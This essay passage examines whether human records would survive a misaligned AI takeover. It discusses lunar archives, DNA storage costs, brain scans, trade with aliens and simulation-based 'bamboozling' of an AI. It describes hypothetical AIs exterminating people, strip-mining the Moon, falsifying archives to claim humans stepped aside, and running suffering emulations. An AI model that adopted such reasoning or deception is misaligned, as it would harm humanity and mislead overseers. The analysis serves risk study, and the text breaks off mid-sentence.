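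A carrier that survives also has to be readable. An M-disk is useless without a Blu-ray drive, which would decay much sooner than the disk. Etched glass needs a sophisticated optical reader. The Rosetta Disk holds far less, some tens of thousands of pages, but reading it takes only a microscope. Its text starts large and spirals down to a tiny size, so a person who picks it up can see that there is something to read.

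The most valuable material would take up little room. Ezell and colleagues estimate 60 terabytes for all books, about 85 for journal articles and a little over 1,000 for films. The developers of etched glass claimed that a coin-sized piece could hold 360 terabytes, enough for every book and article, but by 2018 they had recorded only a small amount of text. The world's total storage in 2021 was about 6.7 billion terabytes, so books account for about one part in a hundred million of it. Much of the rest is duplicates and machine data, but it also includes family photographs, letters and medical records, which a small archive would leave out. People already keep only a fraction of the data they produce. In 2020 the world created or copied about ten times as much as it had room to store the following year.

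### Archives on the Moon

Even a perfect disk won't last on Earth, because erosion and the movement of the continents will eventually remove most traces of civilization from the surface. The Moon has no weather, and its surface changes very slowly. It also blocks half of the ionizing radiation and many of the meteoroids an object would meet in open space, according to *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to look for alien technology.

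Turchin and Denkenberger want to put a message there that lasts 100 million years. They chose that figure by considering who might read the message. If some people survived a catastrophe, their descendants might rebuild in about 10,000 years, and an underground bunker on Earth could preserve the message for them. If everyone died, the next readers might be a new intelligent species descended from quite different animals. They guess that its evolution would take on the order of 100 million years, if it happened at all.

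They consider what could destroy the message. Micrometeorites wear away the lunar surface at 0.2 to 0.4 millimetres per million years, or only 2 to 4 centimetres over 100 million years. Larger meteorites are more dangerous. A one-kilogram meteorite should hit any given 10-metre by 10-metre square about once in 25 million years, with the energy of roughly 100 kilograms of TNT. They conclude that a lander left on the surface would probably be destroyed within about 10 million years, while a small capsule buried a few metres down could last for hundreds of millions. At that depth, data would survive almost anywhere on the Moon, but frozen tissue would need a permanently shadowed crater near one of the poles.

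The plan includes a beacon to help the new civilization find the buried capsule. It would be an obviously artificial pattern of craters or trenches that points to the spot. One-ton projectiles could make craters 5 to 10 metres wide, but the new civilization would probably notice these only after it had begun spaceflight. For astronomers on Earth to see the pattern through a one-metre telescope, the craters would have to be about 500 metres across, which would take nuclear weapons or projectiles weighing many thousands of tons. Cheaper options in the plan include sheets of foil and stone walls that cast long shadows at sunset.

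The paper sets the message's minimum size at about 100 gigabytes, which fits on a 20-gram disk, and estimates that a package of under a kilogram could travel on an already planned mission for around a million dollars. The message would include human DNA and enough about human life for its readers to bring people back and raise them in something like a human culture. In return, the readers would learn how humanity died and might avoid the same fate. The paper acknowledges that the readers could take the information and revive nobody, and that a single small message would most likely be lost.

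Ezell and colleagues propose an archive for different readers, people already living on the Moon when disaster strikes the Earth, and compare it to an aircraft's black box. Lasers on Earth would keep it up to date. In a 2013 NASA test, a laser link sent data from Earth to a spacecraft in lunar orbit at about 20 megabits per second. That rate would carry nearly 80 terabytes a year, about twice the total for new books, articles and films. The link back to Earth ran at 622 megabits per second, which would carry more than 1,000 terabytes a year if the same rate were possible in the other direction. The equipment wouldn't need to last for millions of years because the settlers could repair and replace it. But if the settlers survive, humanity isn't extinct, so the plan would help people recover from a catastrophe but doesn't address how humanity would be remembered after extinction.

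Some archives have already reached the Moon. In 2019 the Arch Mission Foundation, a non-profit that wants to place archives around the solar system, sent a library of 30 million pages there on an Israeli lander, but the lander crashed. According to *Time, bits, and nickel* (2024), another of the foundation's libraries landed successfully on 22 February 2024. Its lander, Odysseus, built by Intuitive Machines, came to rest on its side. On the same mission, the start-up Lonestar sent the Declaration of Independence to the lander and received the Constitution and the Bill of Rights back, according to Astronomy's *How the Moon can save Earth* (2024). In March 2025 the next Intuitive Machines lander took a small Lonestar data centre to the surface, but that lander also ended up on its side and lost power within about a day.

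None of these landers buried its cargo or drew a beacon. Turchin and Denkenberger estimate that a library on the surface would last perhaps a tenth as long as they were aiming for.

### Archives that an AI can reach

These plans assume that the danger will not reach the Moon, but an AI that kills everyone and then expands into space would reach it. The AI in AI 2027 is soon mining planets, and the Moon is the nearest large supply of rock and metal outside the Earth. Burying a capsule two metres down would not protect it from strip mining. The beacon would help only if the AI wanted to find the archive, and such an AI could have kept a copy of the libraries on Earth.

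Moving the archive farther out doesn't help much. Turchin and Denkenberger consider Psyche, a large metal-rich asteroid, partly because its metal would attract any civilization that mines asteroids, but it would also attract a growing machine industry.

The authors partly recognize the problem, noting that if a new civilization arises on Earth to read the message, this generally implies that humanity died before it had built advanced AI. That is mostly right, but Ruins is an exception. Suppose an AI releases a disease that kills every human, then breaks down within a few decades because it can't run the chip factories. The animals and the Moon would still be there, and a buried archive could work as its designers intended. Lunar archives therefore offer some protection against AI, but only if the AI breaks down or has no interest in either the records or the Moon.

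An AI could also falsify archives that update themselves. Both lunar plans include a way to add news from Earth until the very end, so that later readers can learn what went wrong. An AI that had taken control of the transmitters could write the final entries itself. It might record that people had gladly stepped aside, and readers 100 million years later could not easily tell that this was false.

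The two Voyager records are harder to reach. They are on spacecraft that NASA launched in 1977, which are now more than 20 billion kilometres from the Sun and still moving away. Each record holds a little over 100 pictures, greetings in 55 languages and about 90 minutes of music. An AI determined to erase every trace of humanity could send faster spacecraft after them, but one that only wanted the metal would get far more from the nearest small asteroid.

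## Whether records of humanity would be useful to an AI that does not care about us

An AI that had taken over the Earth could reach nearly every archive that people have made, so the records would last only if it left them alone or had a use for them. One argument that it would have a use for them relies on neither kindness nor curiosity:

1. An AI with almost any long-term goal gains from being able to predict other minds that it may meet.
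2. Human history is evidence about how minds arise, and nobody can recover it once it has gone.
3. Keeping the history costs less than it may turn out to be worth.
4. So the AI will keep it.

The AI that values only the digits of pi might still find records of humanity useful. After it has turned the solar system into computers and sent probes to other stars, one of the probes could, a hundred million years later, meet machines that another species built. These machines may want the same stars. If the AI wrongly expects them to share, it could lose many of its computers and calculate fewer digits. Earth is the only planet it knows of that produced a technological species that built an AI, so records of humanity could help it guess how the machines think.

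The argument dates to at least 2012, when Kaj Sotala asked in an online discussion for examples of the claim that AIs would always need people for something. He was collecting them for a survey of ideas about AI risk, which became Sotala and Yampolskiy's *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015). One participant claimed that a broad range of superintelligences, even one that wanted only as many gold atoms as possible, would preserve and simulate their history to understand the aliens they might meet. The participant did not claim this for every superintelligence, or even for 99 percent of those that people are likely to build.

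A more hopeful version is that an AI would find people interesting. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI could test hypotheses about the world without feeling curious, just as chess programs win without feeling dedicated. If it did have a taste for interesting minds, it could probably build some that it found more interesting than ours. The argument about aliens avoids the first problem because it requires only that records of humanity be useful. But other minds might still be more useful to study.

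### What human history could teach it

Whether the records would be useful depends largely on how far ahead the AI plans. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible this year would do better to use the metal in a library's shelves than to preserve the books. One that planned for billions of years might secure its territory before making many paperclips, since a stronger alien neighbour could otherwise take both. It would then want to know what its neighbours might be like, which could give it a reason to keep human records. This reason disappears if there are no aliens within reach, but the AI wouldn't know that at the start.

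The nearest other minds would be rival AIs on Earth. Companies train their models on much the same human text, so human records would help one AI predict another. This reason to keep the records would probably last only until one AI, or one group of AIs, had won.

Some human records would be much more useful than others for predicting aliens. A civilization that had spread between the stars would probably have its own AIs, perhaps in charge, so it would help the AI to know how a species' biology and politics affect the goals of the machines it builds. The most informative human records might then be the training logs and internal emails of a few AI companies, along with evolutionary biology and some economic history. An AI could keep all of these while losing almost everything about village customs.

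All human records also describe only one intelligent species. Eight billion people are a large sample for studying how people differ from one another, but they count as one case for estimating how often intelligent species are warlike, because they share a planet, an evolutionary history and a route to AI. One case is much better than none, but going from a million brain scans to eight billion would teach the AI very little about aliens. A critic in the 2012 discussion similarly argued that the more work the AI had already done on modelling aliens, the fewer useful insights it would get from doing more.

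Critics also listed other things that the AI could study. Other AIs would exist anyway, so studying them would take few extra resources, and they could differ from one another much more than people do. Animals and plants are evidence about evolution too. The AI could also design new creatures and experiment on them by changing their environment, which it could not do with human history. Defenders of the argument can answer that simulations of evolution need checking against a real case, and that humanity is the only real case of evolution leading to AI. This is a good reason to keep some human records, but the check might require only a small part of them.

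If historical records were lost, mostly the details would be gone for good. An AI that lost every mathematics book could work out the theorems again, but not who proved them, because it couldn't infer that from anything else. The general patterns in human history would help an AI most in understanding aliens, and it would also have the best chance of rediscovering them. Names and dates are irreplaceable, but they would tell it very little about anyone else.

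### Learning without human examples

Game-playing programs provide some evidence about whether an AI needs human examples. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo, which had learned partly from records of human games, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. The next year DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which had only the rules and learned by playing against itself, starting with random moves. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. AlphaZero then extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, a leading chess program, it won 155 games and lost 6.

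AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that human players had developed over centuries, and later played some variations of its own more often. An AI that lost every Go book could evidently recover some of the advice in them, but not the names of the players who devised it.

DeepMind also trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero on games that strong humans had played on an online Go server. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but played worse. Human games therefore helped with predicting humans even though they weren't needed to win at Go. The argument about aliens is about prediction, so AlphaGo Zero's victories don't refute it.

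Go is also unusual in that one player's gain is always the other's loss and both can see the whole board. In such a game, a player with a perfect strategy doesn't need to know anything about the opponent. But when partners cooperate, there are often several good ways to work together, and they have to settle on the same one. Carroll, Shah and colleagues tested this in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), using a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which players share a kitchen. Agents that had practised only with copies of themselves worked well together but badly with people, while those that had practised with a model of human play did better with people.

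This seemed to show that an AI needs human data to work well with humans. Two years later, in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse and colleagues trained an agent with a varied population of artificial partners, some skilled and some still learning. When it played with real people, it scored higher than an agent that had practised with a model of human play. An AI could prepare for aliens in the same way, by practising with many kinds of artificial minds instead of studying one extinct species. The result weakens the claim that nothing could replace the human example, although a cartoon kitchen is very simple, and negotiations over a galaxy might depend on things that no artificial partner had tried.

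Researchers have since applied similar ideas to more general AI systems. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training by reward, argued that AI will learn mostly from its own experience. They point out that human data can't contain discoveries people haven't made, and that the best human data in fields such as mathematics and coding is running out. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for proving theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

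*Absolute Zero* (2025), by Zhao and colleagues, describes a model that sets itself programming problems, solves them, and checks its answers by running the code. On average, it did better at coding and mathematics than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people. The "zero" refers only to this last stage of training, because the model had already learned from a huge amount of human text. AlphaProof also started from human work. These systems show that an AI can go far beyond human examples, but not that a general AI could have started without them.

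A superintelligent AI might no longer need human text for engineering, just as AlphaGo Zero did not need records of human games to master Go. In that case, its remaining reason to keep human libraries would be the information they contain about people.

### The cost of storing everyone

Scanning the brain of every living person would be far more expensive than keeping every book, so it is a good test of whether keeping the record of humanity would be cheap. Nobody knows how much information a useful scan would need. A human brain has very roughly 10^14 to 10^15 connections between its cells. A figure of 10^17 bits would allow between 100 and 1,000 bits for each connection. For 8 billion people, this comes to

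8 × 10^9 people × 10^17 bits = 8 × 10^26 bits.

DNA is a convenient benchmark because it stores information so densely. Each unit in a strand is one of four chemical letters, so it can store 2 bits. About 330 grams of single-stranded DNA contain 6 × 10^23 units, so a gram could in theory hold 3.6 × 10^21 bits, or about 455 million terabytes. At that density, the DNA needed to store all 8 billion scans would weigh 220 kilograms.

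Real storage needs spare copies and error correction. In 2017 Yaniv Erlich and Dina Zielinski recovered files perfectly from DNA at 215,000 terabytes per gram, about 1/2,100 of the theoretical limit. The size of the scans is even more uncertain. In 2024 researchers at Harvard and Google published a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, and its images took up 1,400 terabytes. At that rate a whole brain would need about 10^22 bits.

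| Bits per brain | Weight of 8 billion scans at the theoretical limit | Weight at the density achieved in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 2.2 kilograms | 4.7 tonnes |
| 10^17 | 220 kilograms | 470 tonnes |
| 10^19 | 22 tonnes | 47,000 tonnes |
| 10^22 | 22,000 tonnes | 47 million tonnes |

The AI would never be short of material for storing the records. Even 47 million tonnes is less than the mass of Bennu, an asteroid about 500 metres across. The 60 terabytes of books would weigh less than a milligram if stored in DNA at the density achieved in 2017, and everything on the world's disks and tapes in 2021 would weigh about 31 kilograms. DNA breaks down when it is warm or damp, so the AI would have to keep it cold and dry and copy it occasionally, or use another medium.

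The AI would probably lose more resources to the delay from making the scans than it would use up storing them. Making the scans might hold up its spread into space, and the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach while it waits. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that keeping everyone physically alive would probably delay the AI's industrial growth by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He thinks the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually get, and that keeping people only as emulations might use up more like a trillionth. Keeping scans without running them should use up no more than that.

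### Why a low cost may not be enough

An AI that kept the records could delete them later, but deletion would be permanent. Economists call the benefit of leaving such a choice open "option value". This benefit would be greatest soon after the takeover, when the AI had explored nothing and knew least about what it would need.

A simple rule captures the decision. Let *p* be the chance that a record ever proves useful, *v* what it would then be worth, and *c* the cost of keeping it, with *v* and *c* measured as shares of everything the AI will ever own. The AI gains by keeping the record if

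*p* × *v* > *c*.

Suppose *c* is a trillionth, as in Greenblatt's guess for emulations. A one-in-a-million chance of gaining a hundred-thousandth of all resources would justify keeping the scans, because the product is ten times *c*. If the chance were one in a billion, the product would be a hundredth of *c*. Nobody can estimate *p* closely enough to tell which case applies, so the rule doesn't settle whether the AI would keep the brain scans. The books take up less than a trillionth as much space as the scans, and the AI wouldn't have to delay anything to copy them, so almost any chance of their being useful would justify keeping them.

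The value *v* must include only what the record adds to everything else the AI knows. If the AI could learn nearly as much about aliens from artificial minds as from the record, *v* would be small even if aliens were common.

Option value can also seem to justify keeping almost everything. Every beetle and every cave is unique, and any of them might turn out to matter in a billion years, but an AI couldn't leave them all as they are without giving up the use of the planet. It would keep something only if that were a better use of the resources than the alternatives, and being irreplaceable doesn't guarantee that. Text is a strong candidate because it holds so much information in so little space, but living people are a much weaker one, since they need air, food and a habitable climate.

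One defender of the argument pointed to how much people already spend on preserving the past. Museums give a single dinosaur skeleton more room than a person would need, and a richer civilization could preserve much more. But museums keep these skeletons partly because visitors love them, and an AI that wanted only paperclips would not have that reason.

An AI might fail to keep records of humanity even if they were worth the resources needed to keep them. The Redwood Research notes give several reasons why an AI with a slight motive to keep people alive might not act on it, and these also apply to scans. An AI that valued resources much more now than later would see even a month's delay as a large loss. AIs racing against each other might be unable to spare the time. Greenblatt also observes that people and organizations are very bad at doing tasks that take very few resources but are unrelated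 to their main work. An AI running an enormous industrial expansion might be better at such tasks, but it could also never get round to them.

An AI that was unsure of its own goal would have more reason to avoid doing anything it couldn't undo. Suppose it can't tell whether its makers wanted paperclips for their own sake or for people to use. If the paperclips were for people to use, killing everyone would be a terrible mistake by the AI's own standards. But an AI that was certain it wanted paperclips for their own sake would not have this reason for caution, and one with only a slight doubt might be satisfied with keeping scans of people.

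### Whether the AI would need living people

The participant who defended the argument in 2012 thought it gave an AI a reason to keep people as well as records. In *AI Needs Us?*, Tom Dekan makes the stronger claim that an AI that wanted to learn as much as possible would have to keep humanity alive, because no record could replace it. He compares a record to a map, since the only complete map of a city would be the city itself.

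Dekan bases part of his case on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. A million digits of pi have low complexity because a short program can calculate them, while a million coin tosses almost certainly can't be described in much less space than it takes to list them. Dekan thinks a human life may be more like the coin tosses, so an AI couldn't compress it without losing something. He may be right, but this limits only how small a record can be. Anyone can copy a list of a million coin tosses exactly, and the storage figures above don't depend on compression.

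Dekan also draws support from chaos theory. On a billiard table, each collision magnifies any error in predicting the balls' paths. By about the ninth collision, a forecaster has to allow for the gravity of a person standing beside the table. By the 56th, according to a calculation by the physicist Michael Berry, the forecaster has to allow for every particle in the universe. If human societies are this sensitive, even a superintelligence could not calculate exactly what one would do next and would have to watch it.

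The AI probably wouldn't need to know this, though. A living society follows one of many possible courses, and an alien society would follow a different one. Climate scientists can learn what kinds of weather a region gets by running a model many times, even though weather, like a society, is chaotic. Similarly, an AI that wanted to know what kinds of things societies do could probably learn more from a thousand rough simulations than from watching one real society.

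One of Dekan's readers also pointed out that the only way to learn more digits of pi is to compute them, so an AI that wanted to learn as much as possible could just as well turn people into computers. Dekan answered that a superintelligence would prefer to learn about more complex things, such as humanity. The reader replied that the most interesting things are usually ones that somebody made to be interesting, and that in a world where a superintelligence can make such things, humanity would be like rocks in a world that now has life.

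Dekan's argument about testing is stronger. An AI might learn from novels when a joke has gone too far, but it could only test that knowledge on someone who can take offence. Another reader accepted that simulations of people need real people to calibrate them, but noted that the AI wouldn't need those people once it had finished. How long that would take is disputed. A critic in the 2012 discussion thought one generation would supply more than enough data, while the defender thought an AI could study humanity for billions of years without running out of things to learn. Even if the defender was right, the AI would stop studying people when it could learn more by doing something else.

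### Selling the records to aliens

A record that is useless to the AI could still be valuable to someone else. The If Anyone Builds It page describes a sale to aliens as the most plausible story its authors know in which humanity goes on living after such an AI. In this story, the AI keeps records of the people who once lived and sends probes to all the stars it can reach. The probes meet aliens defended by a superintelligence, and some of these aliens want to buy a copy of the record of Earth. They might then run digital copies of people for their own purposes.

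Yudkowsky and Soares don't consider life in an alien zoo a happy ending. They imagine the people there arguing about whether it was technically true that everyone died. They mostly expect a superintelligence to just kill everyone, though they can't rule out that it would keep records.

The AI would have to plan for such a sale very early. It could collect books later, but a brain begins to decay soon after death, so the AI would have to scan or preserve people while it was killing them or shortly afterwards. At that point it might know nothing about any aliens, and the first customer could be billions of years away.

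Greenblatt takes trade with aliens more seriously than Soares does. In the Redwood Research notes, he puts the chance of human extinction at about 25 percent if misaligned AIs take over. He counts people whose brains the AI scans as survivors if they consent or would accept it on reflection, so his definition of extinction is narrower than the one used here. He thinks it about 85 percent likely that the AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about 20 percent likely that such a motive would not be enough. Before he adjusts for other factors, this gives people a roughly 70 percent chance (0.85 × 0.8) of surviving the AI's industrial expansion. The motive could come from the AI caring slightly about people, or from trade with others who want people to survive. In a comment elsewhere, Greenblatt guessed that trade accounted for about 60 percent of his confidence that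 such a motive would exist.

Soares thinks a sale to aliens is possible but too specific to deserve a high probability. Aliens could spend their resources on many other things, and he asks why they would choose us. Greenblatt answers that they wouldn't have to spend much. If keeping people takes a billionth of the AI's resources, a tiny proportion of wealthy aliens could cover it.

A reader of Greenblatt's notes, who gave trade with aliens only a 5 to 10 percent chance of saving people, pointed out that the disagreement depends on whether some aliens would be not just kind but sad that humans in particular didn't exist, even if a trillion happy beings lived somewhere else. People sometimes care this way about a particular species, such as the panda, even when other bears are doing well. But we can only guess whether many aliens would feel the same way about a species they had never met.

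Soares also doubts that being sold would count as surviving. The AI might sell the same person several times. The buyers might wait billions of years before running the copy, or alter the person's mind first. He readily admits that an AI might sell people's brain scans to aliens, but doesn't think every warning about extinction needs to mention it.

The disagreement matters less for records than for survival. An AI with complete scans could offer humans to aliens without keeping any humans alive, and Greenblatt's rough figures suggest that keeping emulations could take up to a thousand times fewer resources than keeping living people. Trade therefore gives the AI a better reason to keep scans than people, unless the buyers would pay extra for people who had never died.

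Alien buyers would also have trouble checking whether the records were authentic. An AI that could simulate people could also invent a species, and make it more appealing than the real one. If the AI had taken the Earth apart, the aliens would have little to compare the scans with, except perhaps some old radio signals they had picked up. So an AI that hoped for a good price might preserve more than it otherwise needed to, including fossils, buildings, and archives from many countries that confirmed one another. But the aliens who most wanted humans back might also object most to dealing with the AI that had killed them, which would give it a motive to falsify the evidence of how humans died while keeping the evidence that they had existed.

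A different proposal would make the AI spare people because it feared that it was in a simulation. Rolf Nelson suggested something similar in 2007, and Bostrom later discussed it under the name "anthropic capture". David Matolcsi developed a detailed version in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). A civilization like ours that built an aligned superintelligence and settled much of the universe could simulate many societies on the verge of building AI, so convincingly that a young AI couldn't tell its world was simulated. If an AI took over one of these worlds and left its people free on Earth, the simulators would give it ten real planets. An AI that took over our world would have to wonder whether it was being tested. By sparing us, it would give up one planet if the world was real and gain ten if the world was simulated, so an AI that wanted planets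 should spare us if it thought the chance of such a test was above 1 in 11. Soares objects that the successful civilizations may be too rare to make a worthwhile offer. If our survival depended on 75 quantum coin tosses landing the right way, only one in 2^75 of the possible worlds would contain survivors, and their combined wealth couldn't buy a single star for the rest. Matolcsi replies that the count could start 200 years ago, when the outcome was less settled. His offer also partly covers records, since he would give two planets to an AI that killed everyone but ran emulations of them with experiences like ours. He wrote the post mainly for AIs to read. Alexey Turchin, who also helped design the lunar archive, wrote *Message to Any Future AI* (2021) for the same kind of reader, promising "several instrumental reasons" not to exterminate humanity.

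### How the AI would use what it kept

An AI that kept scans only to sell them could store them without understanding them. An AI that wanted to use the records to learn about aliens would have to understand at least some of them, but it could read the archive once, write a short summary of how a species like ours comes to build AI, and stop maintaining the original records.

The AI might also run emulations, which could be the worst outcome for the people involved. In 2012, a critic accepted that an AI might study its origins but pointed out that this wouldn't protect anyone's quality of life. To find out how societies like ours develop, the AI would have to reproduce the conditions that shaped them, including famines, wars and short lives. *AI Needs Us?* quotes the novelist Iain M. Banks on a related problem. A simulation accurate enough to be useful might have to contain people who hope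 and suffer, and switching it off would then amount to genocide. This troubles the superintelligent AIs that run the simulations in Banks's novel, but an AI that didn't care about people would have no reason to be troubled.

An AI that kept records of humanity only because they were useful would not be honouring anyone. Margalit's commander, who learned his soldiers' names to improve morale, had to treat them well enough for this to work, but an AI studying the dead would not need their goodwill. It might treat all of human history as a record of weaknesses it could exploit in similar species.

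The AI could also lose its reason for keeping the records. Once it had met some aliens, it could study them directly, and human history would become less informative. If it became sure that it would never meet any, it would have no use for the records and no one to sell them to. It probably wouldn't destroy the 470 tonnes of DNA, since doing so would gain it almost nothing, but it would also have no reason to make the next copy.

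## Whether an AI might care about the people who made it

An AI that cared about people would have a reason to keep their records even if it never found a use for them. It might still cause human extinction if it cared too little to give up the land people lived on, or if it killed everyone early to stop them fighting back. Those who expect an AI to care usually argue that it would be our descendant, be curious about us, or pick up a little kindness from human data.

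### Descent

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known case for seeing intelligent machines as humanity's descendants in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He expected machines to take over from people as grown children take over from their parents, and he thought very little had to be lost. In his view, these descendants could remember almost everything about us, perhaps even the workings of individual minds, and would benefit from doing so.

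*The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) distinguishes two kinds of human heredity. DNA carries the biological kind, while example, language, books and machines carry the cultural kind. Moravec thinks the cultural kind is already by far the larger part of us, measured by information. A fully intelligent robot would carry on our culture without our biology. Our biological heritage would be "safely stored in libraries at least", though it would matter much less. People don't die out in his scenario. The machines move to space and pay for the upkeep of the Earth as a nature preserve.

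By 1995 Moravec expected machines to be less generous with the Earth. Elon University's database of predictions summarizes an interview he gave to *Wired* that year, in which he predicted that machines would gently eliminate people but remember them kindly as their creators. He thought the machines could reconstruct all of human civilization by tracing the movements of atoms backward in time. This would take few of their resources, and they could save space by leaving out whatever was redundant and unimportant.

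The reconstruction is physically doubtful, because much of the information about the past leaves the Earth as light and heat, and no machine could catch up with it. If it did work, the machines would not need to keep records, since they could recover the information at any time. They would also have to decide which parts of human life were unimportant, and might leave out village customs.

Moravec was right that AI successors could remember us, since storing the records would take few resources. The benefit to them would depend on what they could do with the records. Being descended from us would give them a further motive only if they cared about us. Descent doesn't guarantee that, since humans descend from ancient fish and don't commemorate them.

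Moravec expected our values to shape the machines as they learned from us. In *Will AI treat us as its “parents”?*, another page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI trained to love its parents would probably end up with a distorted version of filial duty. They compare this to natural selection, which "trained" humans to leave as many descendants as possible but produced people who mostly care about things that used to go along with this, such as sex and sweet food. The AI might understand exactly what people mean by filial duty and still care about something else.

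Under some of these distortions, records could survive even if people did not. For example, the AI's sense of duty could become a drive to keep its makers exactly as they were. Because living people change every day, the AI might scan everyone, kill them and preserve the scans for a billion years.

### Curiosity

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist known for his work on neural networks, predicts in his 2017 essay for Scientific American's *Falling Walls* that some AIs will remain fascinated with life, including humans, at least as long as they don't fully understand it. He thinks most will be more interested in the opportunities in space.

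Schmidhuber has worked since 1990 on what he calls artificial curiosity. A curious program invents its own experiments and earns a reward for solving problems that it couldn't solve before. In one simple version, the program learns to predict what it will observe, and its reward is the improvement:

reward = prediction error before learning − prediction error after learning

Such a program would get no reward from watching static on a television, because nobody can learn to predict static. It would also get none from a multiplication table it already knew. It would get the most reward from things it can learn quickly, but only until it has learned them.

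Curiosity would give an AI only a temporary reason to keep human records. An AI that read a terabyte a minute would get through the 60 terabytes of human books in an hour. Understanding them might take much longer, and comparing them with one another longer still, but each further reading would teach it less, and eventually almost nothing.

Schmidhuber's kind of curiosity is a reward that engineers can build into a program, whatever the program feels, so Yudkowsky and Soares don't quite answer him by arguing that an AI could do science without feeling curious. Their other reply, that the AI could find or build things more interesting than people, is harder to answer. In Schmidhuber's terms, people would be more interesting only if the AI learned faster from them than from any puzzle it could set itself.

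Even an AI that found people uniquely interesting might treat them badly. *If Anyone Builds It* describes such an AI keeping human brains in amber, storing a file of how our atoms were arranged, or occasionally running emulations in a controlled setting. Yudkowsky and Soares consider these mostly unhappy endings, though some record of humanity survives in all of them.

Schmidhuber also expects many kinds of AI with partly conflicting goals, rather than one that controls everything. This would help records more than people, because people could survive on Earth only if almost every powerful AI left them enough land, air and sunlight, while a library would survive if a single AI kept a copy. If one AI in a thousand remained fascinated with life, it might preserve the books even if the other 999 used up the planet.

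### A little kindness

An AI could also care slightly about what people want without finding them interesting. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares mainly argues that a completely indifferent AI would kill people for their resources, but he also considers this possibility. He compares people to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the invention of the car. Many of the remaining horses are alive because some people like having them around. An AI that felt this way about humans might spare them, but Soares thinks making it care even slightly would be almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. The care would have to last as the AI became more capable and reflected on its own values.

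Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop methods for training AI models on human feedback, replied that Soares should put numbers on the argument. He guessed that an AI could gain only about a billionth to a trillionth more resources by killing people. If so, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would outweigh that gain. A trillionth of humanity's resources comes to about $100 a year, and Christiano thinks people would willingly spend much more than that on many goals, such as protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well, and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

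By kindness, Christiano means giving some weight to what weaker beings that already exist want for themselves. He thinks a mind with many different preferences is likely to have at least a trace of it. Suppose an AI has 1,000 independent preferences, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being kind. The chance that at least one of them is kind is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 63 percent.

The numbers are invented, and preferences from the same training are unlikely to be independent. If the training tends to produce no kindness, having more preferences won't make kindness much more likely. But Christiano also points out that humans, the only intelligent species we know of, are far more than a trillionth kind. AIs learn from what humans have written, and companies train them to behave kindly towards people.

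Generalizing from one species is risky because people might pick out a trait they happen to have and assume that any intelligent mind would share it. Christiano thinks this is a good objection to expecting AIs to like art but a poor one to expecting them to be kind, because any species, kind or not, would have reason to ask whether a superintelligence it was about to build would be kind.

Soares mainly worries that most ways of caring about someone's wishes don't lead to good outcomes. An AI might use a trillionth of its resources to grant people whatever they asked for, and perhaps only the most careful people would avoid ruining themselves. It is also unclear what such an AI should do with a baby, whose present wishes don't include growing up. Soares doubts that humans are kind in the way Christiano describes. He thinks that if we met a young alien species, we would try to teach it the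 meaning of friendship instead of giving it what it wanted. An AI might similarly replace people with improved copies of them.

Christiano answered that helpers don't usually have to solve deep philosophical problems to avoid doing something as bad as murder. He said they can ask the people they are helping, and try something else if those people are horrified. Soares changed his view a little after the exchange, and thought there might be at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that an AI with random drives would keep people alive and warp them to suit itself.

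Another participant thought that kindness towards existing people might disappear when an AI reflected on it. The AI could create vast numbers of new minds, and it might see no reason to favour the ones that happened to be alive when it took over. It would presumably see even less reason to favour the dead.

Christiano found one argument against AI kindness compelling. Evolution shaped human motives mostly before people were clever enough to plan around them, but companies keep training AIs as the AIs become more intelligent. Further training could therefore remove kindness if it lowered an AI's score. But commercial training mostly rewards AIs for at least seeming kind.

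Christiano's argument makes it fairly plausible that an AI would care slightly about something to do with humans, but Soares gives good reasons to doubt that it would care about what people want for themselves. People's survival depends on the AI getting the details right, because a warped copy of a person may be no comfort to the original. Records can survive even if the AI's care is much cruder. An AI fond of an idealized human who never existed might keep real letters and photographs as source material, although it might also edit them to fit the ideal.

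### Greenblatt's estimates

Ryan Greenblatt tried to put the whole question into numbers in the Redwood Research notes, which he calls low-effort and very speculative. He begins with what it would cost an AI to spare people, as a share of all the resources it could eventually get:

| What the AI spares | Share of its eventual resources |
|---|---|
| The Earth and everyone on it | Probably under a billionth |
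| People living in shelters | Less than sparing the Earth |
| People as emulations only | Perhaps a trillionth |

Keeping people alive would hinder the AI almost entirely by delaying it. The AI could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters, then pause while it moved people into them. Leaving the whole Earth intact would cause a longer delay, though Greenblatt thinks it would probably be less than a year. Once the AI's expansion was under way, giving people an entire star would use far less than one part in 10^20 of the total resources.

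He then estimates how many people would die if misaligned AIs took over, and divides the deaths by cause:

| Cause | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25 percent chance that a high fraction of people die | 15 percent |
| The AI wants people dead, or changed in a way as bad as death | 8 percent chance of many deaths | 4 percent |
| The takeover itself | About 25 percent of people on average | 5 percent |

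The last row applies only if industrial expansion doesn't kill everyone. Altogether, he puts the chance of extinction at about 25 percent. In the other 75 percent of cases, he expects about 35 percent of people to die. The expected share of people killed is therefore

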